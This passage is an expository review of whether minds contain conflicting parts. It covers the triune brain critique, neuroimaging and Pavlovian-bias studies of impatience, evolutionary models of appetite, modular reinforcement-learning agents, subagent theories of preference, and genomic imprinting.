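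The idea comes from the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who proposed in the 1960s that evolution had built the human forebrain in three stages, forming what he called the triune brain. Its oldest layer was a "reptilian complex" for instinct and routine, which he identified with the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain. Early mammals added the limbic system, for emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, for reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own memory and sense of time. According to *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, MacLean suggested in 1977 that the three might conflict because their chemistry and anatomy differ. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* partly blames the astronomer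 Carl Sagan for the idea's popularity.

### The brain is not a stack

Living reptiles are not our ancestors. Their line and ours split roughly 320 million years ago, and both have kept evolving. The basal ganglia are also much older than reptiles, because the earliest jawed fish already had them, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes. Steffen and colleagues point out that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different sizes and proportions. They compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a nose that has changed shape rather than a new organ.

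*Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022) compared the brain of the bearded dragon, an Australian lizard, with that of a mouse, using the genes active in each cell. The team examined over 280,000 lizard cells and found 233 types of neuron, according to Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*. The lizard and mouse neurons fell into shared families, which probably go back to a common ancestor, but most areas of the brain contained a mixture of ancient and newer types. If evolution had added new regions and left the old ones unchanged, the newer types should have been concentrated in the new regions.

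The neocortex is the best candidate for a brain region that mammals added. But Quanta Magazine's *Gene Expression in Neurons Solves a Brain Evolution Puzzle* (2023) reports that an earlier comparison of turtles and lizards with mice and humans suggested that the neocortex and a prominent region of the reptile forebrain evolved independently, with each lineage elaborating a different part of the brain it had inherited.

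In a 2020 paper for psychologists, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen argued that brains did not evolve by adding newer layers on top of older ones. They found that most introductory textbooks that discussed brain evolution still described it incorrectly, and argued that the mistake had distorted research on willpower. Psychologists who think of self-control as reason restraining an inner animal tend to assume that taking a reward now is irrational, when it may be the better choice.

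### Two systems or one value signal?

Two systems could compete for control of behaviour even if neither is older. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for two such systems by scanning the brains of 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum and a larger one paid at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the day of the experiment to six weeks later. Only some choices included money that day.

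Several regions were more active when one option was available that day, including the ventral striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Regions at the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, further back, responded equally at all delays and were more active during difficult choices. McClure and colleagues proposed that the first group produces the β in the beta-delta formula and the second produces the δ. When money was available that day, people who chose the later sum had more activity in the δ regions than in the β regions.

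In 2004, McClure and colleagues explained impatience in evolutionary terms, as a competition between automatic processes adapted to particular environments and a more recent, uniquely human capacity for planning. But much of the brain system they linked to impatience is cortex, so it doesn't match the "old brain" of popular accounts. They also took other primates' short waits as a hint that the human prefrontal cortex makes us patient, but three years later, chimpanzees studied by Rosati and colleagues waited for food more often than people did.

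In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) had people choose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months. Because the immediate option never changed, any change in brain activity between choices had to come from the delayed one. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose with the size of the delayed sum and fell as the delay grew, more steeply in people who made more impatient choices. It fell at about the rate each person's choices implied, as it would if these regions carried a single signal of how much the person valued the reward. If they made up a separate impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster.

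McClure and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. An immediate reward is worth more than a delayed one, so a region that tracks value will respond more to it. They corrected for value by assuming that people discounted at a constant 7.5% a week, and they still found the same result. But a constant rate can't capture present bias. For someone with a β of 0.6 and no other discounting, $20 in two weeks is worth $12. The correction would treat it as worth about $17, leaving most of the difference in value between immediate and delayed money unexplained. The extra activity for immediate money could therefore come from an impatient system or from a single value signal in a person with present bias.

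The same doubt applies to a second experiment by McClure's group, in which thirsty people chose between small drinks minutes apart. Reward regions responded more when a drink was available immediately, but this extra response did not occur when the experimenters delayed every drink by ten minutes.

Later researchers have mostly assumed a single value signal. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, a brain-stimulation study from 2020, looked for the discounted value of delayed rewards in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, partly based on a meta-analysis. A 2022 review, *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, describes the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex as representing the value of food, money and other rewards on a common scale. It adds that a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex alters this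 signal when people exercise self-control.

Brain stimulation can show whether a region affects choices, which a scan cannot. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left side of the prefrontal cortex. People then took immediate rewards more often, but their choices between two delayed rewards did not change, and neither did their ratings of how attractive each reward was. So this region seems to help people act on their preference for a later reward when an immediate one is available. This supports some division of labour in the brain, but not the idea that each system assigns its own value to the rewards.

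A theory of two rival systems also has a homunculus problem, as Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pavlovian impatience*. If all motivation belongs to the impulsive system, nothing explains why the controlling system should step in. An account of self-control has to give both systems a motive. Burghoorn and colleagues therefore look for conflict between different ways of controlling behaviour, all of which depend on expected rewards.

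### Reflexes, habits and plans

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of control. Under Pavlovian control, an animal approaches anything that predicts a reward, whether or not approaching helps to get it. Under habitual control, it repeats whatever action was rewarded in the same situation before. Under goal-directed control, it chooses an action by considering what the action will lead to and how much it wants that result now. For example, drifting towards the smell of a bakery is Pavlovian, opening the fridge whenever you get home is habitual, and leaving cake off your shopping list is goal-directed.

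In 1982, Christopher Adams distinguished habits from plans in rats. Some rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets 100 times and others 500 times. Adams then gave them the pellets along with an injection that made them ill, and tested them on the lever without pellets. The rats that had pressed 100 times now pressed less, so they must have connected the lever with the sugar they no longer wanted. The rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing.

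This is much harder to show in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits in the laboratory through longer training all failed. Habit may therefore matter less for a person's first bite of cake than for what she does every evening.

The division between habits and plans doesn't match the layers of MacLean's triune brain. In rats, damage to one part of the medial prefrontal cortex stops them from acting on what they want now, while damage to a neighbouring part stops habits from taking over. The striatum also has one part that supports planning and another that supports habits. So habit depends partly on the cortex, and planning depends partly on the basal ganglia, which MacLean called reptilian.

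### Pigeons that peck away their food

The clearest case of one controller overriding another comes from pigeons. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds before delivering grain. The birds began to peck the key, even though they didn't have to do anything to get the grain. A year later, David and Harriet Williams made each peck turn off the light and cancel the grain. Most of the pigeons kept pecking and lost much of the food they could have had by doing nothing.

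Peter Dayan, Yael Niv, Ben Seymour and Nathaniel Daw explained this in 2006 with a model in which a learned plan and a Pavlovian reflex both influence the same behaviour. A simplified version shows why the birds neither stop pecking nor peck every time. Suppose that holding back is worth 1, since it brings one helping of grain, and that the bird has learned this perfectly. Suppose also that the light creates a pull toward pecking equal to twice the amount of food it currently predicts. If food has always followed the light, the pull is 2, so the bird pecks and loses its grain. As the bird keeps losing grain, the light predicts less food and the pull weakens. Once food follows the light less than half the time, the pull is below 1 and the bird holds back. Food then follows the light more often, so the pull grows until the bird pecks again. The bird ends up pecking on about half the trials.

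In general, the bird pecks on a share 1 − 1/k of trials, and if k is below 1, it never pecks. More practice doesn't help, because the bird already knows that holding back brings food. Real pigeons are at least somewhat sensitive to losing food, though. Federico Sanabria and colleagues found in 2006 that cancelling the food reduced pecking.

Wayne Hershberger's chicks faced a similar problem in 1986. They kept running towards their food cup even though it moved in the same direction as they did at twice their speed, so they could reach it only by running away from it.

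Such reflexes are useful because signs of food in nature are usually on or near the food, and food such as grain doesn't move away. A chick that had to learn from experience to walk towards food would go hungry while it learned, much as Robson and Robalino's animals that learned by experimenting fell behind those born with the right preference. The reflex is a disadvantage only when someone has arranged for approach to fail, or when waiting would have brought a larger reward.

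### How a reflex could produce present bias

Dayan and colleagues suggested that the second kind of misfire explains much impulsive choice. Suppose a woman who doesn't discount future rewards at all can have 10 now or 15 in an hour. She plans to wait, but if seeing the available reward adds a pull worth 7 to taking it, the 10 counts as 17 and she takes it. The day before, with neither reward in view, she would have chosen the 15 and might have paid someone to lock the 10 away. She can therefore reverse her preference, benefit from commitment and feel two motives at once without discounting the future.

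This account differs from economists' model of present bias because the pull depends on the cue rather than on when the reward comes. Hiding an available reward should therefore weaken the pull. In 1970, Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen asked young children to wait for a preferred snack when they could have a less preferred one at any time. The children waited about eleven minutes on average with both snacks out of sight, and about one minute with both in view. That fits the reflex account, though seeing the food could also have made the children hungrier or the wait more boring.

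Chimpanzees provide a cleaner test because no delay is involved. In 1995, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson showed chimpanzees two dishes of sweets, gave away whichever dish the chimpanzee pointed to, and let it have the other. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, even though this left them with fewer. They did much better when numerals they had learned replaced the sweets, so they understood the rule but could not follow it with the food in front of them.

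The reflex may also explain some of the pigeons' impatience described earlier. In Ainslie's experiment, waiting for the larger reward meant not pecking a lit key, which is what Williams and Williams's birds found hard. But Rachlin and Green's pigeons had to peck for either reward, so a general tendency to peck can't explain why they chose the smaller one. The reflex could explain that choice only if it were stronger towards a key that signals food sooner.

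### Testing the reflex in people

Burghoorn and colleagues tested whether immediate rewards trigger a stronger approach response than delayed ones. They first found the sum today that each participant valued as much as €28 in 120 days, which averaged about €13. Participants then played a game with four kinds of gem. They had to learn to collect two kinds by pressing the space bar within 0.6 seconds and to leave the other two alone. In each pair, the correct response earned the immediate sum for one kind and the delayed €28 for the other, and a coloured edge showed which reward was at stake. If the hypothesis is right, people should press more often for the immediate sum, even when pressing is a mistake.

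They did, and Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025), in *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, found the same result in a larger sample. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses in advance for both studies.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 184 | 389 |
| Increase in the odds of pressing when the reward was immediate | 40% (plausible range 6% to 86%) | 46% (plausible range 15% to 90%) |
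| Speed of pressing | No detectable difference | Slightly faster for immediate rewards, on correct presses only |
| Links between extra pressing and questionnaires | None with self-reported susceptibility to temptation | None with any mental health measure or with impulsivity |

The effect replicates, but it is small. In the 2024 experiment, the estimated chance of pressing was 60% for immediate rewards and 52% for delayed ones, and the raw gap was 4%. Experiments that compare winning a reward with avoiding a punishment typically find a gap of 13%. Many participants in the second experiment had no bias or the opposite bias. An earlier experiment by Burghoorn's group found no effect, perhaps because the cues that signalled immediate or delayed money were irrelevant to the task.

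It is also unclear whether immediacy itself caused the extra pressing. In 2024, participants rated the immediate sum higher than the delayed one (74 versus 57 out of 100), although they had chosen as if the two were equally good. The bias was statistically significant only among those who rated the immediate sum higher. In 2025, the difference in ratings no longer predicted the bias.

The lack of links with mental health symptoms fits the theory poorly, because earlier studies have connected impatience with addiction, attention disorders and binge eating. But in this sample the ordinary measure of impatience wasn't linked to any of the symptoms either, so the study had little chance of finding the connection.

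Neither experiment shows that the reflex makes people choose badly between sooner and later rewards. Participants who pressed by mistake got nothing, whereas giving in to cake brings an immediate reward. Burghoorn and colleagues propose a version in which failing to hold back brings a small immediate reward. The rewards were also sums of money that participants might win in a lottery, and food on a plate might have a much stronger pull.

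### What is left of "built at different times"?

The critics of the triune brain accept that some parts of the brain have changed more than others and that abilities arrived in some order. *Brain evolution by brain pathway duplication* describes a mosaic, in which some regions changed dramatically and others hardly at all. *Five Breakthroughs* reconstructs the history of the human brain as a sequence of changes, with later changes depending on earlier ones.

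Selection can only modify an animal that already works, and each modified version has to survive and breed. This can produce inefficient anatomy, such as the route of the nerve that controls the voice box. In fish, its counterpart runs directly to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel near the heart. As necks grew longer, the nerve stayed hooked around the vessel, so in a giraffe it runs down the neck and back up, a detour of several metres. The detour persists because no small change to a developing embryo gives the nerve a shorter route.

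The approach reflex could be a similar inheritance. An animal that lost this reflex before it could plan well would have fed worse than its rivals, so planning had to develop alongside the reflex. The animal would then have two controllers that sometimes conflict, without needing separate old and new brains. Both controllers could use the same brain regions, and both could have changed many times.

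But history explains why the reflex exists better than it explains how strong it is. A reflex, like patience, can evolve in small steps, whereas a giraffe's nerve can't be shortened gradually. Selection could therefore have weakened the reflex if that brought in more food, unless having two controllers is useful in itself. Selection does seem to have produced restraint in some hunters. A cat that sees a bird freezes and creeps, though the bird is as good a sign of food as the lit key is for a pigeon. So the reflex should be weakest in species whose food escapes when they rush at it. Comparing stalkers with grain-eaters on Williams and Williams's task could test this.

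## Would a well-designed mind contain conflicting parts?

Evolutionary history may explain why a pigeon has both a reflex and a plan, but not why selection left them opposed. An animal loses time when it hesitates between two motives and loses food when it acts on the worse one. Selection favours traits that leave the most descendants, so we might expect every part of an animal's mind to work towards that goal. Conflict would then be a defect, unless something makes a single shared goal impractical.

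### Why animals want food instead of descendants

Selection gives animals a liking for food and sex instead of a wish for descendants. Robson and Robalino explain this by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual animal to the firm's manager. The manager knows far more than the owner about how the firm runs from day to day, so the owner lets him make the decisions and designs his pay so that he does well when the firm does. What the animal enjoys corresponds to the manager's pay.

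An individual can know things that selection cannot build in, such as where the food is this season, while selection over many generations can build in facts that no individual could discover, such as the benefits of a balanced diet. Suppose an animal needs both meat and plants, and its rate of producing young is the square root of the product of the amounts it gets. This season, an hour's search for meat yields 0.2 units in the east valley and 0.5 in the west, and an hour's search for plants yields 0.6 in the east and 0.3 in the west. An animal with an inborn habit of feeding in the east does best by splitting its time equally between the two foods, which gives a rate of √(0.1 × 0.3), or 0.17. An animal with an inborn taste for a mixed diet can split its time the same way but hunt in the west and gather in the east, which gives √(0.25 × 0.3), or 0.27. If the valleys' yields are swapped next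 year, the animal with the taste can still reach 0.27 once it learns where the food is, while the one with the habit can reach only 0.19.

Besides having too few offspring to learn from, an animal that wanted only descendants would have to know how its actions lead to them, as Samuelson and Swinkels point out in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). They prove that if an animal perfectly understood the causes and probabilities in its world, a desire for descendants alone would serve it best. But that knowledge is much harder to evolve than a taste. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. Evolving knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take many changes to the brain at once.

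### When appetite should overrule judgement

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as eating food that is risky to get. Its chance of surviving to breed is p if it eats and q if it refuses, and it has imperfect evidence about both. Let δ (not a discount factor here) be its estimate of p − q, and let y be the pleasure of eating, on a scale where surviving to breed is worth 1. The animal eats if y + δ is above zero.

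If the animal always read its evidence correctly, the best y would be zero, and it would eat only because it knew that eating helps it survive. Otherwise the best y is the one that satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

This means that when the animal is exactly undecided, eating and refusing should on average be equally good for it.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal judges it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The animal therefore knows how dangerous the food is but not how dangerous it is to go without. When it estimates the difference as δ, the true difference averages 1/6 + δ/2. This average is zero at δ = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. The chance of surviving to breed is 50% for an animal that takes no pleasure in eating and 52.5% for one with y = 1/3. It would be 55.6%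 for an animal that knew q.

Sometimes this animal judges that it should refuse and wants to eat anyway. If its estimate is −0.2, it believes that eating would lower its chances by 20 percentage points, but in such cases eating raises them by about 7 on average. An animal that always followed its own judgement would therefore do worse.

The pleasure an action gives does not have to match how valuable the action is. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. An urge should be strongest where an individual's own judgement is almost never a good reason to resist it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which we can partly control but cannot put off for more than a few seconds.

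### Why the food in front of us pulls harder

One level of appetite cannot suit every situation. The movements of prey change quickly, but a hunter can observe them, so a hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is probably right. Famine is harder to predict, because even many good years don't rule out a bad one. Someone who thinks she can safely refuse the meat in front of her is therefore more likely to be wrong. Selection should favour a weak appetite for meat she would have to hunt and a strong appetite for meat she already has.

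Suppose the best pull is 0.10 for hunting and 0.33 for meat at hand. If people enjoy meat by 0.10 and also dislike leaving visible meat uneaten by 0.23, both pulls take their best values. Suppose a woman judges that her chance of success in life, in the model's sense, is 0.5 if she eats the meat and 0.7 if she doesn't. Eating is worth 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60 to her, refusing while she can see the meat is worth 0.7 − 0.23 = 0.47, and never having seen it is worth 0.70. So she eats the meat but wishes it hadn't been there. Samuelson and Swinkels describe the same ranking for a bowl of cashews. People like it best when the cashews are out of sight, but they would rather eat them than look at them and resist.

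In this account, the pull of visible food is useful rather than a flaw left over from the past, which is one possible reason selection did not weaken reflexes like the pigeons'. The account also predicts that people will want to keep temptation out of sight, but in ancestral conditions, hiding the food would have undone the correction that the pull supplies. The basic model leaves out the earlier choice of whether to be near the food, so it doesn't explain why people can avoid temptation so deliberately.

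The theory is also hard to test. It seems to imply that the pull should be strongest where people's information is worst, but Samuelson and Swinkels warn that this doesn't always follow, because only cases where someone is nearly undecided matter. Although the woman is torn, she weighs everything on a single scale, so her mind doesn't contain two parts with opposed goals.

### When conflicting parts do better

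In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyze decision-making structures mathematically. They find that under natural physiological limits, the best system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has one purpose. They note that such conflict looks harmful compared with seamless decision-making. Their result implies that selection on the whole animal can produce conflict between its parts without acting on the parts separately.

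This example, which is not from their paper, shows how a limit can have this effect. A bird decides whether to fly to a bush. The trip uses 1 unit of energy. Berries are worth 4, and a hawk at the bush means an average loss of 10. Berries and a hawk are each present half of the time, independently. One part of the bird's brain can detect only berries and the other only hawks, and each can only push for going or staying. The bird goes if both push for going.

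| At the bush | Gain from going | Berry part pushes for | Hawk part pushes for | The bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berries, no hawk | 3 | Going | Going | Goes |
| Berries and a hawk | −7 | Going | Staying | Stays |
| No berries, no hawk | −1 | Staying | Going | Stays |
| No berries, a hawk | −11 | Staying | Staying | Stays |

The bird makes the best decision every time and gains 0.75 per opportunity on average. The berry part favors going whenever there are berries, however dangerous the bush is. The hawk part favors going whenever there is no hawk, even if there is nothing to eat. The two parts favor opposite actions in half of the cases.

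Now suppose that each part pushes for whatever is best for the whole bird, given what that part can detect. When there are berries, a hawk is there half of the time, so going loses 2 on average and the berry part pushes for staying. It also pushes for staying when there are no berries, so its output no longer carries information. The hawk part pushes for going when there is no hawk, because going then gains 1 on average. The bird gains 0.5 per opportunity if it follows the hawk part alone, and it never leaves if it needs both parts to push for going. It therefore does better when neither part aims at what is good for the bird as a whole.

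If a single part could detect both berries and hawks, it would also gain 0.75, with no conflict. The conflict results from the brain having fewer connections. But this example doesn't prove that the parts have goals, because we could also call them a berry detector and a hawk detector, and detectors don't have goals.

*Selection processes for subagents* (2022), an essay of self-described rough thoughts, suggests other reasons why selection might favour separate goal-seeking parts, or subagents. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee before it can judge how strong the predator is. If each plan takes a lot of working out, it is better to prepare both at once and drop one when the predator's strength is clear. Separate parts also limit damage, since a harmful mutation in the part that finds food need not affect the part that hides from predators. The essay offers no data for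 either idea. A comment on it relates subagents to limits on attention. Nobody can consider everything about a possible future at once, so the same future may attract a person when she thinks of one aspect and repel her when she thinks of another.

### Learning with one module for each need

Computer simulations have tested whether separate parts help an animal learn. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. The simulated animal moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had four internal levels, comparable to the body's levels of water or sugar, and each rose only when the animal reached the matching resource. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 with each step,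 and the animal's task was to keep them all at 5. The resources never ran out. The animal could see only its own levels and the squares around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn.

One version of the animal had a single neural network, which learned from one reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, and each learned from a reward for one need. Each module estimated how good every possible move would be for its own need. The program added the four estimates for each move and usually chose the move with the highest total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes this design as independent subagents that compete when the animal chooses an action.

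Learning programs usually need to make some random moves, or they may settle too early on a poor habit. Dulberg and colleagues made every move random at first and reduced the share to 1% over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the four modules did about equally well however short the period was. With almost no random moves, the modules did at least as well as the best single learner.

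Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules made each other explore. When the animal is short of water, the water module's estimates dominate and the animal goes to the water, so the other three modules learn about places they would not have chosen. Once its water level is high, another need dominates and the animal moves on.

Halfway through a second test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the animal had experienced. The modules kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's became unsteady and did not clearly recover.

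The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), repeated the comparison in various environments. Animals with modules again explored without outside prompting and coped better with changes. They also kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. The group attributes the last two advantages to this exploration and to a more efficient internal representation of the world.

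### Was the single learner a fair rival?

The 2022 comparison was fair in several ways. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total and received the same information. Dulberg and colleagues also tested a range of values for the discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, and gave both versions the value that worked best for the single learner. That value was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 0.1% of its full value.

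But the two versions' rewards weighted the shortfalls differently. For the single learner, the program raised the shortfall in each of the four levels to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. The reward was the fall in this number. For a module, the same formula reduces to the square of one shortfall. Suppose the animal is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of sugar, and its other levels are right. A small gain in water then brings the single learner 64 times as much reward as an equal gain in sugar, but only 4 times as much if we add up the modules' rewards. Dulberg and colleagues scored both versions by the simple sum of the shortfalls, which gives the two gains equal weight. The modules' rewards were therefore closer to what the experiment measured.

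The difference matters most in the test with the fixed level. If all four levels are 1 unit from their targets, reducing one shortfall from 1 to 0.9 gives the single learner a reward of 0.088. If a different level is stuck 15 units from its target, the same improvement gives a reward of only 0.0008, because the sum inside the square root is now so large that changes in the other needs hardly affect the root. A module's reward for the improvement is 0.19 in both cases. So the single learner may have neglected the other needs because it was hardly rewarded for meeting them, rather than because it lacked separate parts. A single learner that received the sum of the four modules' rewards would be a better comparison.

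The exploration result is harder to explain in this way, because a longer period of random moves improved the single learner without any change to its reward formula. But that result concerns how quickly an animal learns, and a single learner with enough random exploration came close to the modules. The experiments therefore support separate modules for animals that must learn in one short life with little room for error, though they do not show that a mind with separate goals is better once it has learned.

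Conflicts between the modules were also settled in a fixed way, by adding up their estimates. This sets a fixed exchange rate between needs, since a given gain in water always offsets the same loss in sugar when the estimates are equal. The animal as a whole therefore weighs its needs on a single scale, even though the modules push in different directions.

### Drives with no exchange rate

Could an animal do well if it had no way to weigh its drives against each other? Economists have a standard argument against inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. Theorems based on arguments like this suggest that anyone who cannot be exploited must act as if she gave every option a score and chose the highest.

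Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, pointed out that a person can avoid exploitation without having a score for everything. She may refuse to trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent person would trade freely. She acts like a committee that changes something only if no member objects, where one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms.

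The same can apply to an animal with a drive for food and a drive for safety. Suppose it can be in one of three places, which have the following ratings for each drive.

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 1 | 2 |
| Thicket | 2 | 3 |
| Meadow | 3 | 1 |

The animal moves only if both drives rate the new place at least as high as the current one and at least one rates it higher. It will go from the ledge to the thicket, but not from the ledge to the meadow, which is less safe, or from the meadow to the thicket, which has less food, so where it ends up depends on where it started. Nobody can lead it in a circle at a loss, because every move raises at least one rating and lowers neither.

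Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as the number of options is finite. He took this as theoretical support for the idea that people contain many subagents with competing wants. But being able to describe behaviour this way doesn't show that the subagents exist, because a single mechanism that keeps an animal where it is unless a move is clearly better would produce the same choices.

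In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee gives up nothing, crediting the objection to a colleague. The animal above avoids certain losses but also misses certain gains. Suppose it starts half of its days on the ledge, with a chance to move to the meadow, and the other half in the meadow, with a chance to move to the thicket. Under the veto rule it never moves, so its ratings average 2 for food and 1.5 for safety. If it accepted both moves, it would spend half of its days in the meadow and half in the thicket, and the averages would rise to 2.5 for food and 2 for safety.

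If chances to leave the meadow were twice as common as chances to enter it, accepting every move would yield less food on average than expected from that exchange rate. The animal could then take only half of the chances to leave. It would spend as much time in the meadow as under the veto rule, and it would replace all its time on the ledge with time in the thicket. An animal that accepts these moves ranks the thicket above the meadow and the meadow above the ledge, so it has a single ranking, with an exchange rate between its drives.

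The 2023 argument is informal and assumes, among other things, that both members of the committee expect the same opportunities. It needs changes if the value of a place varies over time, and it requires something to set the exchange rate in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* notes that evolution could set the rate by favouring preferences that work well together, even if the drives themselves take no account of the future. Selection should therefore tend to replace vetoes with trade-offs where the same choices recur often enough.

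The committee model also fails to explain present bias. If a patient drive and an impatient drive each had a veto, a person who planned to wait for the 15 would do so, because the patient drive would block the switch to the 10. Weakness of will looks more like one drive overpowering the other. A comment on Wentworth's original post makes a similar point about people who act against their better judgement.

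### Three meanings of conflict

Most divisions of labour in the brain involve no difference in goals, though discussions of the divided mind often treat any such division as evidence of conflicting motives.

| Relation between parts | Example | What would settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | One part detects berries and another detects hawks | Sharing what each part detects |
| Competing | Two brain systems need the same limited supply of energy | More energy |
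| Different goals | One drive favours eating and another favours staying safe | An exchange rate, or one drive prevailing |

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* presents a 2011 economic model in which brain systems compete for the energy that neurons need to fire when a person does several tasks at once. Information about how much energy a task requires is available only to the system performing it. The best arrangement limits each system's supply, and the limit falls as the other system requests more. The systems can compete in this way without opposing each other's tasks. Competition can even help the whole brain. In a 2026 study by Luppi and colleagues, described in Biotech Spain's *Competitive interactions are key to explaining the dynamics of the human brain*, networks that combined cooperation with competition processed information more effectively.

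Inconsistent choices aren't evidence of different goals either. Glimcher (2022, *Efficiently irrational*) argues that people's inconsistency reflects the best balance between judging precisely and limiting the energy the brain uses to do so. Suppose a person judges two rewards worth 10 and 9, and each judgement is off by a random amount, typically about 1. She will choose the worse reward about 24% of the time. If she halved the errors, she would choose it about 8% of the time, but the extra precision might use more energy than the better choices saved. Her choices can therefore vary from day to day even though no part of her wants the worse reward.

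Parts of a mind are in motivational conflict only when their goals differ. To demonstrate such a conflict, a researcher would have to show that two parts still push in opposite directions when both have the same information and enough resources. Boysen and Berntson's chimpanzees come close to meeting this test, because they knew the rule but still pointed to the larger dish of sweets.

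## Do genes in one body favour different choices?

In the earlier examples of useful conflict, parts of a mind could push in different directions, but the whole animal's success had one measure, its number of descendants. The genes in one body, however, do not all have the same chance of turning up in that body's relatives. Some biologists think this could give parts of a mind goals that really differ.

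### Why genes usually agree

Most genes come in two copies, one from each parent, and each copy has a one in two chance of passing to each child. Whatever helps the body raise more children therefore spreads these genes equally. The philosopher David Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, compares them to equal shareholders in the body's reproductive success. When biologists write that a gene "favours" an action, they mean only that selection spreads variants of the gene that make the action more likely.

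Some genes get into more than the usual half of a parent's offspring. In *Genetic conflict within the individual*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers describes the t-haplotype, a variant stretch of chromosome 17 in mice. A male with one copy can pass it to 90% of his offspring because it disables the sperm that lack it. This lets it spread even though males with two copies are sterile.

Mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus, comes only from the mother, so a plant's pollen doesn't spread it. In many plants that can fertilise themselves, mitochondrial DNA makes the pollen sterile, and genes in the nucleus often restore its fertility. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers expects a small section of the genome to lose when nearly all the other genes oppose it. He considers conflict between the genes from a person's mother and those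 from the father more important for humans.

### Genes that depend on the parent

For most genes, it makes no difference which parent a copy came from. In the 1980s, biologists discovered exceptions, and they call the cause genomic imprinting. It works in three steps:

1. As eggs or sperm form, the mother's ovary or the father's testis puts chemical marks on certain genes.
2. In the child, these marks silence one parent's copy, or make it less active. For some genes it is always the father's copy that goes quiet, and for others the mother's.
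3. When the child grows up and makes eggs or sperm, the body erases the old marks and sets new ones according to its own sex.

A man can therefore pass on a gene he got from his mother, but it will carry a father's mark. Researchers know of about 150 imprinted genes in mice and a similar number in humans, out of more than 20,000 genes in each.

The main explanation for imprinting concerns how much food a fetus takes from its mother. Her later children may have a different father, and would then carry none of the first father's genes. So if the fetus takes so much food that she has fewer children later, the genes it inherited from its father lose less than those it inherited from her.

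Two mouse genes fit this well. Igf2, which is active only when inherited from the father, makes a mouse about 40% larger at birth. Igf2r, which is active only when inherited from the mother, destroys about 70% of what Igf2 produces and makes the mouse about 30% smaller. Producing a substance and then destroying most of it is wasteful, and Trivers treats such waste as a typical sign of conflict.

### Half-brothers and shared food

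The biologist David Haig developed this explanation. In Edge's interview *GENOMIC IMPRINTING*, he imagines a man who could die to save three half-brothers who have the same mother but different fathers. Each half-brother has a one in two chance of carrying any gene the man got from his mother. The man would lose one copy of the gene and save one and a half on average, so selection on genes active only when inherited from the mother favours the sacrifice. None of the half-brothers carries the genes he got from his father, so selection on genes active only when inherited from the father opposes any sacrifice for them. An ordinary gene, which acts the same whichever parent it came from, has a one in four chance of being in each half-brother. The sacrifice would save three-quarters of a copy on average for each copy lost, so selection on ordinary genes also opposes it.

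Suppose that helping a maternal half-sibling lowers the helper's reproductive success by C and raises the sibling's by B. Selection on genes that are active only when inherited from the mother favours helping if B is more than 2C, while selection on ordinary genes favours it only if B is more than 4C.

The same difference can affect patience. Suppose a boy can eat 10 units of food now, while he is alone, or wait until tomorrow for 15. By then his maternal half-sister will be back, and she will eat 8 of the 15. Suppose also that no one discounts the future and that each unit does her as much good as it does him.

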